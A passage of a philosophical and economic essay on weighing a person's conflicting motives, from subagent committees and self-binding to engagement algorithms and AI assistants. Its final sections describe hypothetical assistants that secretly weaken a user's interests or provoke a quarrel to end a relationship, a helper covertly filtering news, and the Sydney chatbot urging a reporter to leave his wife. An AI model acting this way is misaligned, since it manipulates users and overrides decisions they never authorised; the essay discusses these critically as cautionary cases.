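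*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) uses only utilities of one or more because it finds that the product works poorly below that. If we add 1 to all the writer's scores, writing gets 2.0, scrolling 3.12 and the attack 2.8. The attack, which was worthless when the lowest score was 0, is now a close second. Nothing in her mind determines which version is correct, unless there is a fact about what would happen if her motives failed to agree.

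### Committees with a veto

Unanimous consent only requires each motive to rank the options, so it needs no scale or weights. She changes what she is doing only if the change is not worse by any motive's ranking. When all three motives are included, every change is worse by at least one ranking, so she continues what she is already doing. If she starts the evening writing, she keeps writing, and if she is already typing the attack, she posts it.

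In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that a trader can't exploit such a committee by leading it through a circle of bad trades, since each step must leave no member worse off. The committee's preferences are incomplete. It has no preference between writing and scrolling, but unlike an indifferent agent, it won't switch even if someone makes the other option slightly better. Wentworth also argued that a committee whose members each have a utility function can represent any consistent but incomplete preferences. That seemed to support describing people as collections of subagents.

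He withdrew the argument in 2023, after Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee can do better. *Why Not Subagents?* uses the example of two friends, David and John, who have to share a pizza and can each veto a swap, to explain the change.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

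John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could each agree to give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the two probabilities correctly, they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the agreement moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 units of utility on average.

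The writer's case has the same structure if her spite is off the committee. Her ambition and her urge for distraction both prefer scrolling to posting the attack, but her ambition ranks writing above both and her urge for distraction ranks it below both. Her urge for distraction would therefore block a change from the attack to writing, and her ambition would block a change from writing to scrolling. If each block sometimes fails, in the right proportions, she writes as often as before but scrolls on some evenings when she would have posted the attack. Each such evening is better by 0.2 for her ambition and 0.6 for her urge for distraction.

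If her spite also has a veto, this gain disappears, because her motives no longer all rank any pair of options the same way. By the 2023 argument, the committee already has a utility function, which assigns all three options the same number. That is a strange way to describe a woman so torn. Giving a disowned motive a veto can therefore block a bargain that would have served both her other motives, and it leaves her with a utility function that can't guide her choice.

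*Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and lists several gaps. The members might disagree about which offers are likely to come. The argument also requires them to look ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future when they trade. And a real person's motives may not keep the agreement, which was also a problem for Hanson's truce. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the members have reason to settle on some complete ranking, and they still have to bargain over which one.

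### Coalitions

Adding up utilities can also give extreme results. Suppose the writer has four free hours, each hour of writing is worth 1 to her ambition, and each hour of videos is worth 1 to her urge for distraction. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the sum is highest if she writes for all four hours, and with equal weights every division of the time gives the same sum. The product of the two utilities is highest when she splits the time evenly. Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, thinks the inflexibility of the sum suggests that the theory of utility functions leaves something out. A weighted sum gives the members no way to build in respect for each other's interests, and the member that loses out has a strong reason to abandon the deal.

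This objection is weaker than it looks, because few pleasures are as good in the fourth hour as in the first. If the value of each activity grows with the square root of the time she spends on it, the same weights of 1 and 0.5 give 3.2 hours of writing and 0.8 of videos. Ngo's point about abandoning the deal still holds, because a neglected motive may ruin even the plan that is best by this calculation. He would have subagents bargain over a method of making decisions, such as voting, instead of over every outcome in advance.

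He, Lee and Kondor formalize part of this picture. They represent a subagent by how likely it would be to bring about each outcome, and use the logarithm of each probability as its utility. The whole agent combines the subagents' probabilities by a weighted product. They prove theorems about when every subagent does better by its own standard in the combination than it would alone. This can't happen with only two outcomes. If ambition alone would lead the writer to write on 80% of evenings and distraction alone on 30%, any combination falls between the two, and each does worse than it would alone.

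With three outcomes, combining motives can benefit all of them. Suppose ambition alone would have her write on 30% of evenings, scroll on 0.1% and read a good novel on the rest, while distraction alone would reverse the figures for writing and scrolling. An equally weighted product of these probabilities has her reading novels on about 95% of evenings, and both motives do better than they would alone. But if we average the probabilities instead, no combination benefits some motives without harming others. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to letting a randomly chosen dictator decide.

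They also find subagents that no choice of weights can reconcile. Even when a part gains from joining a group, the smaller parts inside it may lose. If the urge for distraction is made up of curiosity and boredom, for example, a compromise might benefit the urge as a whole by satisfying curiosity but leave boredom worse off. Whether an arrangement is good for all the parts of a person therefore depends on how finely someone divides her. The theory was designed for neural networks, and its authors say that its components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. The theory shows what follows if a mind has such parts, but it isn't evidence that the writer's mind has them.

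Bargaining can also preserve the influence of old motives. *Coalitional agency* suggests that a simple subagent, such as a childhood goal, may keep its influence as others become more sophisticated, because it secured that influence earlier. That may well be true of people, but it explains why a motive has power over someone without showing that it deserves any. If having influence first were enough to deserve it, a grudge someone had held since she was twelve would have a stronger claim than any motive she acquired later.

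### Several selves and one welfare

Economists can sometimes measure a person's welfare without choosing one set of weights. Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences that a person has at the same time. More than one set of preferences usually fits the same choices, so they use all the sets that fit to put bounds on how much a change helps or harms the person. For example, the sets that fit the writer's choices might imply that an app that locks her phone makes her better off by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. If the range runs from −0.3 to 0.5 instead, her choices don't show whether the app helps her.

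A range doesn't hide the uncertainty, and it is sometimes enough to make a decision. But the method infers her preferences from her choices, so it includes her spite if that helps to explain them, whether or not she approves of it. It might also include her disapproval as another of the conflicting preferences. Someone who thinks she gains nothing from hurting her rival would object to the list of preferences before considering the bounds.

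Pettigrew's weights apply to whole selves at different times. He thinks a person should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that passes from one member to another. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects but also has duties to her colleagues.

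Suppose Aneri now values a conservation job at 8 and a police job at 4, but would value the police job at 9 if she became an officer. Taking the conservation job would leave her values unchanged. If her present self gets weight *p* and her future self gets 1 − *p*, the conservation job scores 8 and the police job scores 9 − 5*p*. She should therefore join the police only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight.

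Pettigrew gives reasons for weighting selves that don't depend on how strongly each self feels. *Choosing for changing selves* argues that future selves have a claim because they will live with the decision, and that past selves may have one if they made sacrifices that put the present self where she is. The writer's younger self, who gave up her weekends to learn how to write, might have a claim on whether she finishes the book. But this doesn't tell us how to treat a motive that one of those selves had and rejected. Pettigrew needs a utility function for each self before he can average them, and the question about spite arises for every one. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, likewise observe that economists routinely assume multiple selves, but that which self has authority is an important question.

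Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, takes a test that economists normally use for different people and applies it to one person at different times. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. If an evening of videos gives the writer 3 units of happiness tonight but takes away 5 tomorrow, tomorrow's self could in principle compensate tonight's self for stopping. Rasmusen argues that this can justify banning a vice, but only if the person cannot borrow as much as she would like, presumably because someone who could borrow freely could already move benefits from tomorrow to tonight. The test still requires measuring tonight's happiness and tomorrow's on a common scale.

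### Whether parts can be treated unfairly

All these rules come from theories about groups of people, and a well-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of people. It would let one person suffer so that others could gain more in total, even though their gains do not compensate him. John Rawls complained that utilitarians extend to society a way of choosing that suits one person, "conflating all persons into one".

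The objection assumes that a single person may trade her own losses against her own gains. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, points out that we don't think someone should have fewer happy days in total to spread them more fairly over her life. If the writer misses an evening of videos and finishes her chapter, both the loss and the gain are hers. Nobody has sacrificed her for someone else, so the objection doesn't apply to adding up her motives unless those motives have interests of their own.

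This removes one reason for choosing the product or the veto, which is that they protect each member from losing everything for the benefit of the rest. That protection matters a great deal if the members are people. But if the writer's spite is only a feature of her, an evening that does nothing to satisfy it is unfair to nobody. She may still have a practical reason to satisfy a motive to some extent. If it would otherwise keep her awake, for instance, the right amount depends on how much sleep she would lose.

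Parfit's view of personal identity complicates the matter over longer periods. He thinks a person's survival consists in bodily continuity and in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, and that these connections vary in strength. Most of us think a child's hardship is easier to justify if it will benefit him, even if only as an adult, than if it will benefit a stranger. But if the connections between the child and the adult are weak, the two cases are more alike than we thought.

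One could respond by demanding fairness between the stages of a life as well as between people. Parfit suggests that the opposite response, giving less weight to fairness, may have more support. If the unity of each life is less deep than we believed, then so are the boundaries between lives, and it may matter less who receives a benefit as long as someone does. He accepts that a benefit to one person can't compensate another person for a burden, but he thinks it might still morally outweigh that burden.

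Neither response affects the writer's choice this evening, because the connections between one hour and the next are as strong as they ever are. They matter more in another of Parfit's cases, in which a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, and he tells his wife that if they do, she should think of the man who remains as someone else. He is disowning a motive he doesn't have yet. If he is right that the older man would be someone else, that man's wish to keep the land has no place in the young man's utility function, for the same reason that a stranger's wish doesn't.

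Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend should refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and we don't need to suppose that the man who begs is a different self to explain this. The writer's spite at ten o'clock is much more like the smoker's craving, because it comes and goes within a day, and she has the same memories, plans and friends when she feels it as she had when she rejected it at lunch.

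## When someone else must decide which motives to serve

Parfit is confident that the friend should refuse the smoker. The writer gave her phone to a friend at lunch, and the friend faces a similar decision when she asks for it back at ten. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, found such cases harder than they look. He asks, if someone wants our help in restraining him later, against the wishes he will have by then, "how do we decide which side we are on?"

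### Taking sides

Most changes of preference don't require anyone to decide which preference to serve. A traveller who will want to watch a film tonight books a hotel room with a television. Schelling is interested in the traveller who knows he will want to watch a film and would pay extra for a room with the television disconnected.

Most people side with the friend who wants to quit smoking. If he begs for a cigarette, Schelling says, we may give in, but we feel guilty. When someone has asked us to restrain him later, we usually feel bound to the person who asked, because that is who we will face tomorrow. Often we can also point to something wrong with the later state. A man who refuses to get up is only half awake, and one who gives away his savings may be drunk or wild with relief. But we can't say this of the writer at ten, who is awake and sober and knows when her chapter is due.

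Schelling's most vivid example comes from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith presses a red-hot iron to the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them to stop, though he understands what an untreated wound may do. Schelling first thought this an easy case because Ahab would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what the thanks would prove. If the other leg turned out to be infected, Ahab might take back his thanks for fear of being burned again. Schelling was siding with the Ahab who wants to live, although he concluded that he could not tell whether an hour of extreme pain is worse than losing one's life.

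The helper is not neutral either. "I write only when I am awake," Schelling remarks, so nobody speaks for the self who would rather stay in bed. We also like other people to be sober and punctual for our own convenience. The writer's friend may be looking forward to the book or tired of hearing about the rival.

Looking for the person's real self may not help a carer decide which motives to serve. Schelling imagines a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die and is relieved every midday that nobody took him seriously. The night-time self may be in a passing gloom, or the daytime self may have forgotten the agony. Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic, in which case the carer would have to deal fairly with two sets of needs.

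The writer's case is easier in one respect. The patient seems to reach opposite judgements about his life, whereas the writer at ten o'clock wants the phone but still thinks she ought to be writing. If she said she had reread the contract and the chapter could wait until Monday, her friend would have much less reason to refuse her the phone.

### Binding a later self

The friend's promise has no legal force. Schelling points out that an American could not legally bind a weight-loss farm to keep him there once he asked to leave. The law enforces promises to other people but not vows to oneself.

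Psychiatry has come closest to an exception. Schelling cites a 1982 analysis by Rebecca Dresser of the voluntary commitment contract, in which a patient authorises a psychiatrist to commit him to hospital during a later episode even if he then refuses. Dresser shows that an arrangement that seems best for such patients might still conflict with broader constitutional principles. Dutch law has allowed a form of self-binding directive since 2008. In a 2021 study of British people with bipolar disorder, Tania Gergel and colleagues found that most of those who gave their views supported such directives, and their usual reason was that illness distorted their thinking.

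That reason is better than the directive having come first. Suppose the writer, furious at midnight, tells an AI assistant to post the attack at noon and to ignore her if she tries to cancel it. At noon she is horrified. If earlier instructions always took precedence, the assistant would have to post it. Schelling warns that the "wrong self" might act first and use the law to protect its power. He reports the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, but the writer at midnight does both.

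A binding commitment can also outlast its purpose. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Other people can also force someone into a commitment. A judge in Los Angeles offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to sterilisation. If psychiatric directives became common, a hospital or a worried family could similarly pressure a patient to sign one.

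Delay avoids some of these problems. Schelling notes that the law mostly guards against impulsive decisions by making people wait, for example by requiring notice before a marriage. The friend could agree to return the phone twenty minutes after the writer asks for it. A craving will often have passed by then, but a considered change of plan will still stand. The friend should also ask why the writer wants it, in case her brother is back in hospital.

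### Two standards from economics

A government or an employer can't have a conversation like this with everyone it affects. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a standard that relies on people's choices without guessing at the preferences behind them. One option counts as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the standard doesn't rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel let a planner first exclude some choices, such as those made by someone who misunderstood the options.

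This standard avoids Infante and colleagues' objection to preference purification because it doesn't assume a rational agent inside the writer. But it gives her friend almost no guidance. At lunch she chooses writing for the evening. At ten she usually chooses videos, and about one night in three she chooses the attack. Since she sometimes chooses each option when the others are available, the standard ranks none of them above another. It could still rule out a phone-locking app that costs twice as much as an identical one, provided she never knowingly buys the more expensive one. Ranking her evenings would require discarding either her choices at lunch or those at ten, though she misunderstands nothing at either time.

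Thaler and Sunstein are more willing to take a side. In a 2003 article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, they describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first. The director has to put something first, so they think it might as well be what would make the customers better off. Anyone who wants cake can still reach it. They aim to make people better off by those people's own standards, which is easiest when a person has a settled goal. Sunstein's 2018 reply to Robert Sugden gives the example of a GPS device, which helps drivers reach places they already want to go. Sunstein recognises that people's own standards are harder to apply when they have no clear preference beforehand, or when the nudge itself shapes their preferences.

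By this test, the writer's friend could keep the phone in a drawer across the room, because the writer has said she has trouble with self-control. This respects what she endorses and still lets her get the phone. If the friend has misjudged her, the writer loses a few seconds. The method is less useful when a motive is strong enough to send her across the room every time, and it would not have helped Ahab.

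### When more engagement means less utility

Companies that run online platforms arrange options for millions of people and judge what those people want mainly by what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, the company wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats long sessions as evidence of happiness.

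The model divides a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one. Suppose the writer opens a video app. While her reflective system is interested, each video is worth *v* to it on average, and the time spent on any video would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each video, it remains interested with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. But the impulsive system makes her continue with probability *p* after each video, before the reflective system can act. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. The expected length of a session, *T*, and her expected utility, *U*, are therefore

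*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*U* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*U* = *v*/(1 − *q*) − *WT*

The term *v*/(1 − *q*) is the total value of the videos she wants, and *WT* is the cost of all the time she spends. More engagement therefore means less utility whenever the total value rises by less than *W* for each video added to the session. If only *p* rises, the total value doesn't change, so every added video costs her *W*. With *v* at 3, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.8, the results are:

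| Probability that impulse keeps her watching (*p*) | Videos watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, her reflective system predicts a loss, so she does not open the app. If a company made its videos steadily harder to stop watching, engagement would rise until she suddenly quit.

She might also watch 14 videos because they were good enough to hold her reflective interest that long. In that case, with *p* at zero, the session would be worth 28 to her. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length.

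Making videos harder to stop watching can benefit her, because the same qualities may make them more enjoyable. Suppose *v* equals 3 + 0.8*p*. Her utility rises from 10 to a peak of 11 when *p* is 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps growing until *p* is about 0.93, where her utility is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective system's perspective from the start and call its preferences the person's "actual" ones, but it doesn't follow from their equations that these are the preferences that matter. Someone who counts every motive could add whatever the impulsive system gets from each extra video. If that is worth 0.4 on the same scale, an extra video leaves the viewer 0.6 worse off instead of 1, and if it is worth more than 1, she gains. But if she keeps watching without liking it, as Robinson and Berridge think some addicts may do with drugs, there is little to add, and the long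 session is bad for her on either view.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what an engagement algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated its tone, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

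Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18). The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Its choices also left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

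So engagement and stated wishes differed slightly over politics, but in general the algorithm did slightly better than showing the newest tweets. The ratings are also a limited test of endorsement. A person can want to see more tweets like one that amuses her and still wish she were less interested in them. Some participants may have claimed to dislike angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study compared their feeds at only one point in time.

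Milli and colleagues then built a third set for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about twenty. These contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Many people seem content to read abuse of their opponents and will say so when asked. A company that switched from engagement to stated wishes would serve some people's spite just as well, because they don't disown it. However, about half of the tweets available for this set came from the engagement algorithm, so people might have chosen more civil political tweets from a larger selection.

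### What an AI could serve

An AI assistant that can talk to its users might do better than a ranking algorithm, but it still needs a way to interpret their requests. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar represent a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into decisions. An AI that serves what the person wants might serve the decision this process produces, the goals of the parts, or the decision a better process would have reached.

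Serving only the decision can harm the person who made it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help him be more productive at work. The assistant works out that he would get more done if he stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art. It may be able to predict that he would hate this, but it is built to do what he asked, so it starts weakening those interests. If the writer asked for help with her chapter, such an assistant might encourage her to drop her brother.

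An assistant that serves the parts of a person can override the person's own decision. In another example, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and that with enough reflection she would leave. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The assistant might be right about the relationship, but she asked for a holiday, and it has made a decision about her life that she had not made or authorised.

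Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that a better bargain among the parts, which seems like a compromise between these, is safe by default, because extra computing power may strengthen some parts more than others. They also discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If no other arrangement would improve one party's prospects without harming another's, as each party judges its own, then over time the machine must favour the party whose beliefs best predict what happens.

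When motives are treated as parties with their own beliefs, they will in effect bet on those beliefs. Suppose a writer's ambition is sure that her book will be finished by spring, and her urge for distraction is sure that it won't. They would agree that ambition gets most of next summer's evenings if the book is done by then, and distraction gets most of them if it isn't. Each would expect to gain. If the book is late, ambition loses those evenings because its forecast was wrong, even though the book is as worthwhile as before. Kulveit and Hadshar call this result "somewhat cruel".

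In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that he had also come for a shocking story, and he got one. It would be perverse to call this good service, but "doing what he wanted" is too vague a standard to explain why, because it doesn't specify which motive counts.

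One of their readers proposed that an AI should just follow instructions and avoid doing damage. Kulveit replied that almost any action risks some damage, and that understanding an instruction already requires a detailed model of what the person means. Another reader noted that people disagree about what counts as damage. Even so, a ban on changing what someone cares about without her consent would rule out the productivity assistant's plan and would not require a theory of her true values.

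### Reliance a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies a form of idealised endorsement to dependence. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on the model is fine, but that changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills. The model may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should show that it cares about the person having other support too. Anthropic also wants people to return to the model as they would to a trusted friend, not out of compulsion.

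Carlsmith, who wrote parts of the document, doubts that idealised endorsement always gives a definite answer. His doubts matter less here than for a whole utility function. Most ways of reflecting would probably lead the writer to accept help with spelling and reject an app she can't put down. They might lead her to different answers about whether to let a model draft her chapter, since that depends on whether she wants the book to exist or wants to write it.

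Anthropic combines this test with respect for users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and warns against paternalism. It admits that it finds the balance difficult and that its models may not always behave as intended. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says its models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. OpenAI ranks instructions by whether they come from the company, developers or users. That ranking alone does not settle the writer's case, because she made both requests, at lunch and at ten, as the same user. A model that always followed the latest instruction would give her phone back.

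### Authority and its limits

The writer's friend has a reason to follow what she endorses even if endorsement doesn't determine what is good for her, because it is her evening and she gave the friend the phone. Heathwood could think that an hour of videos would benefit her and still agree that the friend should keep the promise. So people who disagree about what belongs in her utility function can often agree about what her friend should do.

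But this authority comes from her, and it weakens as the helper relies more on guesses about her.

| Why the friend keeps the phone | What the friend could tell her tomorrow | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She asked at lunch | "You told me to." | She had a good reason to change her mind |
| She would ask if she thought about it calmly | "I thought you'd want me to." | The guess reflects the friend's tastes |
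| She would approve after years of reflection | "You'll understand one day." | She may never agree, and nobody can check |

In the first row, the friend is carrying out her plan, but by the last, the friend has replaced it with another, as the holiday assistant did. Idealised endorsement is therefore riskier as a guide for a helper than as an account of value. An error about what she would approve of makes a theory wrong, but a helper who acts on that error also takes a decision away from her. The risk is greater if she can't see what the helper is doing. She knows that her friend has the phone, but she may never learn that an assistant has been leaving her rival's name out of the news.

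What a person actually endorses is also an imperfect guide. A patient with anorexia might ask an assistant to help her eat less and to ignore her if she says she is hungry. Schelling expects us to sympathise with most people who are trying to abstain, but he makes an exception for girls with a phobia of fat. However, a general permission to override people's considered wishes would also have allowed attempts in 1960 to "cure" gay men against theirs.

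A helper can refuse to take part without taking control, which is part of the answer. The assistant can decline to plan the patient's diet, tell her why, and suggest that she see a doctor. Overriding her refusal of treatment needs much stronger grounds, such as an immediate danger to her life and good evidence that starvation has impaired her judgement. The assistant can also decline to post the writer's attack, whether she asks at midnight or at noon, because it would hurt someone else, and it can do so without deciding whether her spite is one of her values.
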